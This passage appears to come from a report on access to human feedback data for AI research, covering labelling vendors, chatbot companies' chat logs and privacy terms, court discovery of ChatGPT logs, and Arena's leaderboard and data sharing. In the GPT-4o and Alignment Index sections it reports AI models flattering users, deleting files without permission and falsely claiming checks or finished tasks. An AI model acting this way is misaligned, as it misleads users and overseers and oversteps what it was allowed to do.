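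Scale said it had not changed how it protected customer data, and Perrigo reports a fear of leaks but no actual leak. The fear alone could still drive customers away. If it did, an owner that had bought the company to see its rivals' orders would lose those orders, so the purchase would be a poor way to spy on them for long.

### The market in late 2026

In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) puts the company's network at more than five million experts. Part of the $750 million went to employees selling their shares, but Mercor has not said how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*).

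*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a financial document about Mercor obtained by the news site The Information. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter.

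*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes Mercor in its title as a contractor that can hold OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. Judging by the 91% figure, the developers seem to have at least as much power over Mercor, since losing a few of them would remove much of its income. Mercor knows this and is seeking business from banks and other ordinary companies. It expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

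For now, this dependence probably makes a vendor cautious about outside research. A university wanting to study how labellers judged answers from one lab's model would be asking the vendor to upset a major customer for a small fee.

In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through software or a supplier that the target relies on. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports a four-terabyte data leak and a class-action lawsuit. Meta, a large customer, suspended its work with Mercor, and in July Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) still described Meta as a customer lost to the breach. Mercor grew despite this, and in June its revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year.

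The breach also shows that a labelling company can be a security risk even if no rival lab owns it. Several competing labs send work to the same firm, so intruders who breach it may learn about all of them.

Surge AI, a competitor of about the same rank as Scale, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. Its founder, Edwin Chen, says it was profitable almost from its first day. It went without outside investors for years, and in 2025 it was in talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation above $15 billion, according to *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (韦, 2026). Scale survived the departures, and in October 2026 何允中, who leads its post-training and evaluation research, still counted it with Mercor and Surge among the large suppliers that try to cover every kind of data.

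### Exclusive and shared datasets

Labelling companies sell some datasets to a single buyer and others to several. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that a lab and a vendor sometimes design a dataset together for only that lab to use. The vendor may sell other datasets to several labs, which spreads the cost of experts, software and checking across them. The article also mentions reports of exclusive buyouts but gives no source for them, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

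Sales to China better show how far exclusivity extends. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarizes a Forbes investigation, which estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. Forbes got this estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, in connection with work for Chinese labs.

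The founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, have publicly criticized Mercor over these sales, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The dispute is over whether Mercor's data helps Chinese labs copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied this and said that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue.

At the June rate, 1% of Mercor's revenue would be $20 million a year, or 4% of the $500 million estimate. Either other vendors do nearly all of this business or one of the two figures is wrong. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

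A vendor that sells an American lab exclusive use of a dataset can still hire similar experts to write similar tasks for a competitor. Universities can place orders too, but the price and their place in the queue usually stop them.

### From preferences to rubrics and simulated offices

Labelling companies now sell much more than people's choices between two answers. In the 钛媒体 interview, 何允中 attributes the change to a limit of preference data, which teaches a model what people like even when no answer is clearly correct. A stricter method works for mathematics and code, because a program can check whether the result is right. Developers wanted something similar for medicine or finance, where a correct answer exists but experts may word it in many ways.

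Their solution was the expert's rubric, which lets a fairly weak AI model do the marking. 何允中 compares this to an assistant grading history exams with a professor's marking scheme.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, identified as Katya, who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her content marketing work. Several hundred people on her project invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, and the managers never said whose model she was training, only that it belonged to "the client". They suspended the project two days after she started and later cancelled it.

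The newest product is a training environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises a job. 硅星人 gives the example of a boss who says only that they want to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. The model has to work out from old messages who that person is, check the calendar and book the trip. The vendor must build a working imitation of a company's email, calendar and booking system, and reset it after every attempt. Some checks are automatic, such as whether the model sent an email, but others need a rubric, which may have 40 or 50 items and sometimes more than 100.

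Vendors buy the records of bankrupt companies to fill these imitation offices. One vendor, Humanlaya, wants records from companies that had about 100 staff at their peak. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications to train AI models.

Experts disagree about how far the shift has gone. 何允中 sees somewhat less demand for rubrics that grade plain text. 孙一铀, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the work of writing down experts' subjective judgements has barely begun. Environments still use rubrics, and some still use people's preferences between results.

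A rough calculation shows how the change affects cost. It uses invented working times and assumes that workers earn $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor.

| Record | Cost of one | Cost of 1,000 | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | $4.50 | $4,500 | Six minutes' pay |
| Expert rubric | $135 | $135,000 | Three hours' pay |
| Recording of a complete work task | About $1,500 | About $1.5 million | A top price reported in China |

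The first two rows leave out recruitment, checking and the vendor's margin, and senior professionals cost more. 韦 gives a range of 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $75 to $150) an hour in China.

Rubrics and environments are expensive, but anyone who can get them can use them to grade whatever a new model produces, whereas preferences between two old answers lose value as models change. Mercor demonstrated this with 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. After training on them, Qwen3.5, an openly available Chinese model, solved 27% of 480 separate test tasks on the first attempt, up from 16%. Tasks stop being useful for training once models can solve them all, and labs do not buy the same material twice, so a vendor that has delivered tasks in one branch of law has to move on to another. Releasing used tasks might then cost little, if the contract allowed it.

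Rubrics probably make secrecy worse. Preference data reveals a lab's aims only indirectly, while a rubric states what the lab wants from its model, so the lab has more reason to hide it. For the same reason, a safety researcher would learn a lot from a rubric, such as whether the developer had asked for flattery to be penalized. A rubric would reveal less about what ordinary people prefer when they aren't given one.

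### What a university group can buy

The only discount Lambert describes is one that vendors sometimes give on the first batches of data so that a new customer's team will keep buying. A university could buy only the discounted batches, but those also have the most bad labels. It would do better to offer the vendor something besides money, such as a respected research group's name, and ask in return for a lower price or permission to publish the data.

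Vendors have limited room to cut prices because most of the price goes to the workers. If a company with Mercor's 33% margin gave up all of it, a $500,000 contract would still cost about $335,000.

A group that needs less data can recruit people itself. At the rates in the table, 5,000 comparisons would cost $22,500 in pay, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The group would also have to write the instructions, check the work and run the model, but it would own the results and could release them. It could study how people judge flattering answers from any model it has access to, though this would not show how a company's own labellers had judged such answers.

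Rubrics and environments are harder to pay for, though experts sometimes help a university directly. 孙一铀 works on Agents' Last Exam, which a Berkeley research centre built with more than 300 professionals, who submit projects from their own careers. The tasks cover 55 occupations, and each comes with a simulated workplace and a way to check the result. Mercor also publishes benchmarks and advertises ready-made datasets, which might suit a group that can do without feedback on its own model.

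## Chat logs and ratings held by AI companies

Labelling companies sell judgements from paid workers. The maker of a popular chatbot also collects judgements from people who use it for help. These users type real questions, correct wrong answers, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes choose between two answers shown side by side. All of this data is on-policy, meaning that it concerns the company's current model, and the company has little reason to sell it to a rival.

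Users also give feedback without meaning to. *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a 2023 post by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, gives as examples closing the tab while the model is still writing, pausing for a long time, complaining, and clicking the button for a new answer. Lambert expects this behaviour to reveal what users want, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record what they think they should approve of.

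A rival would have to spend heavily to match the volume of feedback. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, over a billion people use its models each week. If one in a thousand of them made a single side-by-side choice, OpenAI would gain a million comparisons a week. Buying that many from paid labellers would cost $4.5 million a week at the $4.50 per comparison assumed earlier, and the comparisons would not be on users' own questions. The loop that Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning then helps the company keep its lead.

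In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list other information that only the companies can see, including reports of safety incidents and internal test results. They argue that the people best placed to find harms in a product also have a financial reason to play them down. They sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use, compared with 6% of the university papers. Lack of data may partly explain the universities' low share, but academics can study persuasion in their own experiments and mostly chose other subjects.

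### What the companies' terms allow

Until 2025, Anthropic stood out for not training its Claude models on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, people on the free and personal paid plans had until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats. Anthropic keeps the chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. A user can change the setting later, and deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. Anthropic also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years.

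These terms do not cover business, government or education plans, or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of having their chats used for training. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and must decompress them before anyone can search the text. According to a court motion by a group of publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI keeps even deleted chats for 30 days.

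Google also used consumer chats from its Gemini app for training in 2025 unless the user switched off the setting that saves activity. It kept chats for 18 months by default. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, even after the user deleted the original.

A user who agrees to any of these terms helps the company train its models but does not give universities access to the data. Opt-outs also leave gaps in the companies' own training data, and these gaps are probably largest for people who worry about privacy.

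### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

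Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped a launch, so it had to weigh their concerns against good test scores and the approval of users in a small trial. It chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model. OpenAI therefore checked the update partly with the same kind of signal it had used for training. If users like being flattered, a trial using these measures makes extra flattery look like an improvement.

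In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, its fuller account also mentioned changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, though each change had looked good on its own.

With the ratings and the chats, an outsider could check whether users gave a thumbs-up more often to answers that agreed with their mistakes. To measure how much the ratings affected the model, a researcher would also need to know how heavily OpenAI weighted each reward signal, and would ideally retrain the model without the ratings and compare the two versions. OpenAI's account included neither the weights nor the results of such a comparison.

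### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on how people use their chatbots. Anthropic produces its reports with Clio, a system it introduced in 2024. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude gives each group a title, and Anthropic drops groups that come from too few users. An analyst might then see the title "advice on a difficult relationship" and the group's share of conversations.

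Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to a US government list of work tasks. It shows, for example, how much people use Claude for programming, and how often they hand over a whole task instead of working through it with the model. Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio left out businesses using the API. The Economic Index added some data on API use in September 2025, after their paper appeared.

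OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used an AI model to sort about a million messages by topic and purpose. OpenAI told the court that it had removed identifying details first and that nobody on the research team was allowed to read the messages. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

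In the study, 1.9% of messages fell under relationships and personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so that would be around 340 million a week. This shows safety researchers that many people seek personal advice from ChatGPT, but not whether the advice was good or whether the model agreed with people who were wrong. The sample also left out users who said they were under 18, so it can't be used to study teenagers.

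Studies like these answer questions that the company chose in advance. To check whether long use of a chatbot strengthens some people's delusions, a researcher would have to follow the same people's conversations for weeks, and a table of topics does not contain those conversations.

### The privacy case for withholding

People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. OpenAI's examples are a letter to a lover, a question about immigration status, and the details of someone's finances. The conversations that matter most for research on flattery or emotional dependence are often the most private.

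Chat logs can still identify people after their names are removed. OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but the company did not design it to remove private facts that don't identify anyone on their own, such as an illness. Several such facts together may point to one person. For example, neighbours could recognize a school nurse in a small town who has twins and asks for advice about leaving her husband.

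Even search histories, which are less revealing than chat logs, can identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

Editing the nurse's chat log more heavily would protect her better, but it would also remove what she said about her marriage, which a researcher needs to judge whether the model flattered her. The log also discusses her husband, who never agreed to any terms.

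Consent is a problem even for the users who typed the chats, because few expect a university to read them, whatever the terms say. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI argued in a separate privacy suit that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two other users allege that outside companies review chats without consent. If OpenAI's reading of its terms is right, consent may be less of a legal obstacle to research than the company's privacy arguments suggest. Users could still feel betrayed, and some would stop confiding in the chatbot or stop using it.

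Privacy is a strong reason to withhold full conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold other records. A count of thumbs-up clicks reveals little about anyone. Comparisons that paid labellers made on invented prompts contain few private facts, so a company needs another reason to withhold them, such as protecting its methods from rivals.

### Twenty million conversations in court

A copyright lawsuit has made judges weigh access to ChatGPT conversations against users' privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted conversation logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. According to the law firm Anderson Kill,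 the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats.

The two sides then disagreed about who would search it. OpenAI wanted to find the conversations that matched the publishers' articles and hand over only those. For the rest, it would supply labels from classifiers, programs that sort chats by type. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million, contained their material.

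In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI had argued, as part of its defence, that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, so the unrelated chats were evidence too.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards he found sufficient: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the data. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court protected innocent people's wiretapped calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*). He also found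 no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive method.

The dispute over redactions continued after the order. OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, had over 19 billion redactions, which Wang estimated at more than a thousand per log. She called it "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a less heavily redacted version in January.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She again required a procedure to protect users' privacy, as shown by an excerpt in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

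In July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. They allege that OpenAI could already search 78 million de-identified conversations it held, while telling the court that it had no such tool. They also say that it let more than a million of the 20 million chosen conversations be deleted and replaced them with others. OpenAI rejects the accusations (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main copyright claims could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

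Only the parties' lawyers and experts can use these logs, and only for the lawsuit. Safety researchers have no copyright claim that would force OpenAI to produce others. But the two judges accepted that a company can disclose private conversations if the sample is limited and enforceable rules bind the recipients. A company could voluntarily give researchers access under similar conditions. In a suit by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations.

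De-identifying 20 million conversations might take little staff time. An OpenAI engineer estimated that one person could do it in three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, or about three to four working days. File retrieval and computing would cost more, but the public version of the publishers' motion blacks out those figures.

### Ways to give researchers some access

One option is to let researchers study the data in a secure room, on the company's machines, and take away only results that the company has checked for private details. The publishers inspected OpenAI's training data in a similar way, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI replied that the publishers had requested the change that caused the problem, had stored their work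 on a temporary drive, and only needed to run the searches again.

The two sides in a lawsuit have more reason to obstruct each other than a company and the researchers it invites. Still, visiting researchers would depend on the company to install software and keep the machines running. They would also have to pay for travel and spend weeks away from other work, which a small group may not be able to do. An independent host, such as a statistics agency, would make researchers less dependent on the company, but it would have to protect another copy of the chats.

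The company could instead run searches for researchers and send back only totals. This protects privacy better, but researchers then have to trust that the search is accurate. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations, or 1%, contain real flattery. A classifier finds 8,000 of them but also wrongly flags 19,800 of the other 990,000, or 2%. The company would report 27,800 cases, or 2.8% of all conversations, and most would be false alarms.

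Someone has to read a sample of the chats to catch such an error. The company's own reviewers could do this by following the researcher's instructions. Alternatively, the researcher could add a few hundred invented chats and see how many the classifier labels correctly. Neither check would prove that the company had searched all the relevant logs. The National Law Review article makes a similar point about lawsuits, where one side cannot confirm that the results are complete if the other controls the search tools.

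Companies could give researchers access to reward models without sharing any users' chats. In the 2023 post, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query its reward models. A researcher could submit the two answers about bats and see whether the one that repeats the user's mistake scores higher. Shapira and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison on a large scale with public reward models.

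Lambert recognized that companies might fear helping competitors copy their models. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that risk. The scores would also be incomplete, since OpenAI combines several reward signals, and would not reveal which human judgements produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have opened their chatbots' reward models in this way.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers regular access to data from deployed models. Because disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits, they propose some legal protection in return. They say existing academic partnerships usually offer narrow access and require the company's approval before publication. If companies could only check papers for private details, users would be protected just as well, and companies couldn't block findings they dislike.

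## Arena and the votes its users cast

Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI models for free, and it publishes some of the judgements it collects. It started as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

A user types a question and gets answers from two models whose names Arena hides. The user votes for one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad, and Arena then reveals the names. If the user continues, Arena picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes in mid-2025 were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and ranks the models on a public leaderboard.

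The votes are unusually well suited to research on sycophancy. Users can reject both answers, an option labellers lacked in the Anthropic dataset that Yeh and colleagues audited. The person who asks the question also judges the answers, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. A researcher could test that by asking other people to judge the same pairs of answers, then checking whether they side with the user's mistakes less often than the user did. The results might not hold for everyone, since about a quarter of the new prompts in mid-2025 concerned coding.

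### From a Berkeley project to a $3.1 billion company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, when they launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Contrary Research describes it as a side project within LMSYS, a research organization. They worked closely with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, and the three founded a company around the site in 2025.

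In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service for AI labs and other businesses. LMArena said at the launch that customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, samples of the feedback, and agreed delivery dates. By June 2026 revenue was running at $100 million a year. Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur.

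Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its annualized revenue was $30 million. In October they invested another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena sells services to companies whose models it ranks. It promises to test every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions.

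In June 2026, Arena reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Arena does not pay the voters. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* contrasts them with the contractors Scale and Mercor pay, and says people come to Arena to try unreleased models. At the $4.50 per comparison assumed earlier, 82 million votes would cost $369 million. A lab would probably pay less for Arena's votes, because the voters follow no instructions and may click without reading closely.

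### What the public gets

Arena shared much of its data at first. In July 2023, when it had collected about 53,000 votes, it released 33,000 conversations with the votes on them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, none of which was available to others.

The main public releases since the launch are:

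| Date of release | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33,000 conversations | Full text and votes |
| July 2023 | 3,300 comparisons | Judgements on 80 set questions, mostly by graduate students |
| September 2023 | 1 million conversations | Full text without votes (LMSYS-Chat-1M) |
| By April 2025 | 100,000 conversations | Full text and votes |
| By April 2025 | 1.9 million votes | Votes and model names without the text |
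| April 2025 | Over 2,000 votes | Comparisons involving Meta's Llama 4 |
| 2025 | 24,000 conversations | Text and votes for models that search the web |
| 2025 | 140,000 conversations | Full text and votes from April to July 2025 |
| April 2026 | All published leaderboards | Scores without conversations or votes |

LMSYS-Chat-1M is useful for studying what people ask and how models respond, but it does not record which answers people preferred. The four large datasets that contain both text and votes total about 297,000 conversations, or roughly 0.4% of 82 million votes. The first release covered 62% of the votes collected at that point.

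The total number of votes is uncertain. In February 2026, Arena mentioned "5+ million" votes when it launched a tool built on them. On the day Arena announced 82 million, Constantin put the number of comparisons at more than 10 million. These figures may count different things. Even if the total is 10 million, the public has the text and votes for only about 3% of it.

The data Arena releases is still valuable to outsiders. The 140,000 comparisons from 2025 would cost $630,000 at $4.50 each, more than Lambert's figure for a small labelling contract. Arena also kept many offensive conversations in the 2023 release, tagged with warnings, so that researchers could study how people misuse chatbots.

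The newest of these large datasets ends in July 2025, so it is now better suited to research on flattery than to training a current model. Anyone who trains a model on the answers must also follow the terms of the companies whose models generated them.

### What developers get

Developers can put an unreleased model on Arena under a made-up name. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on the model, gives the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site. It also gives the developer conversation data "to help them improve their models", after using software to remove personal details. Arena commits to releasing only "a fraction of the data" to the public.

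Through Arena, a developer gets feedback from ordinary people on its own model's outputs before the model goes on sale. The developer may then withdraw the model, so these users might never see it again.

The policy sets no limit on how much of this data a developer can have. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered samples of up to 20% of the votes from a private test. It also let developers ask for early access to conversations that included their own model's answers, with the rival model's name hidden if necessary.

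At least 20% of Arena's comparisons must be between two publicly available models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model that is being tested privately. Arena has not published the actual share.

A company that runs its own model sees the questions Arena users ask it, even if Arena later shares nothing, because Arena has to send those questions to the company's servers to get answers. The company does not see the votes this way.

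### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Arena had given a few large companies far more data and more chances to do well than everyone else. It combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had become suspicious when a Cohere model seemed to appear too rarely. Their co-authors worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that also has models on Arena.

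Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in comparisons. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%. Another 41 models with a fully open-source licence received 8.9%.

Arena showed some models much more often than others. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest figure for the Allen Institute. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had stopped using 205 of 243 models without announcing it. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of those 205, and developers get no new data from retired models.

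"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private Meta models on Arena in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Testing many versions gives a company more feedback, and it can raise the published score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 20 points too high.

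Singh and colleagues also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from Arena. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the one trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. They considered this a conservative estimate of what companies with private Arena data could achieve.

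### What survives Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. Its strongest objection was that the training experiment did not show that Arena data would double a model's win rate on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes. A model might have learned to write answers that the AI judge rates highly but people like less. Arena later found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did, which makes this more plausible.

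But Arena has since produced better evidence that its votes are useful for training. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, on 5 million of its users' votes together with scores from written rubrics. The model rose to second place on the live image leaderboard, where people judge the outputs. The rubrics may explain some of the gain, and the result may not hold for text. Still, it supports the claim that Arena data helps developers do well on Arena. None of the public releases in the table includes anywhere near 5 million votes with the answers attached.

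The data shares reported by Arena and by Singh and colleagues are close. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only about 9%. That 9% covered only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. On either count, closed models received about 60%. Arena defended showing the best models more often on the grounds that users prefer them. That may be a good reason, but large companies have many of the best models, so the policy gives them more data.

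Arena argued that all developers could privately test as many versions as Arena had room for. It said that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those tests were for the study itself, in which Singh and colleagues submitted private models to measure the effect of repeated attempts.

Arena also pointed out that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, but in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions at once. A small developer reading the old rules might well have missed that option. In any case, a company that builds 27 versions of a model benefits more from unlimited testing than one that can afford only two.

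Singh and colleagues' warning about inflated scores has held up less well. Arena said a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, 11 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal rival from 50% to just under 52%. That could still change the order of closely matched models at launch, when a high ranking attracts the most attention.

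The most important finding about access to feedback therefore stands. Companies with many leading models receive most of the data that the public gives Arena for free. Arena's reply did not dispute the 27 Meta models either.

### Which policies changed

In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Willison, Arena said that the high-scoring version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public.

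After *The Leaderboard Illusion* was published, Arena began keeping a public list of retired models and stated in its policy that any developer may test several versions. It now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until users have cast enough new votes after its release.

Arena did not adopt two of the most important proposals from Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to publish the score of every private version and to limit each company to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time. Private results still go only to the developer, and the only limit mentioned in the policy is Arena's capacity.

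In 2025 Arena also promised that from July it would release every vote used for its leaderboard, along with the names of the models. Outsiders could then have recalculated the rankings, though without the text they could not have studied why people voted as they did. The 2026 policy no longer contains this promise. Arena still says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data, but outsiders with only some of the votes can at best check the scores approximately.

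### The sessions behind the Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 sessions where they carried out tasks for real users. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers. The index covers faults such as doing things the user did not ask for, attributing facts to the wrong source and falsely reporting that a task is finished. Some models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

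Arena says it records more than votes in these sessions, including users' corrections, praise and complaints, the commands a model runs and the resulting errors, and whether the user downloads the finished work. Its users produced 128,244 such sessions in one week. At that rate, the whole index is based on roughly five days' worth of activity.

Outsiders can see the scores, but Arena does not appear to have released the 90,000 sessions. Without them, outsiders cannot check, for example, whether a model that claimed to have tested a program had skipped the test or had run it in a way that Arena's analysis missed. If an AI model sorted the sessions, it might also have been more lenient towards models from its own family, and a researcher would need to reread a sample to find out. Independent checks are especially important because AI labs are among Arena's paying customers.

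Arena has a good reason not to put everything online. People use these sessions to write software for their employers, analyse finances and edit documents, and removing names would not make a company's code or accounts safe to publish. Arena could instead let researchers read a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and it already has a programme that might allow this.

Arena's *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers up to $50,000 per project and, in some cases, access to its datasets under agreed conditions. Safety and alignment are among the eligible subjects, and researchers may publish their work as usual. But only tenure-track faculty at American institutions can apply, a restriction the autumn 2026 call kept. An independent safety group or a European university would therefore need an eligible professor as a partner.

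The first seven projects, which Arena announced for spring 2026, include one at Carnegie Mellon University on whether it is possible to game the leaderboard with cheap training on preferences. Singh and colleagues raised a similar question. Arena did not say which projects would receive data, or whether any would receive the sessions behind the index.

### Building another Arena

Researchers who cannot get Arena's data could collect their own. The software is the easy part, because Arena has published the code for its rankings. Attracting enough people is harder, because a new site starts without users or exclusive models. Users visit Arena partly to try models they cannot find elsewhere, and developers bring those models to Arena because it has so many users.

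Yupp, a startup that launched in 2025, tried to overcome this by rewarding users for comparing answers, but it closed in March 2026. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that paying users is not enough to reproduce Arena's position.

A safety group needs only enough people to answer its research question, not millions of visitors or a leaderboard that companies care about. An ordinary research grant could pay those people, and the French government runs its own public arena. But neither option gives researchers the public's reaction to a developer's unreleased model, which Arena can give the developer.

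## Reddit's licences for forum conversations

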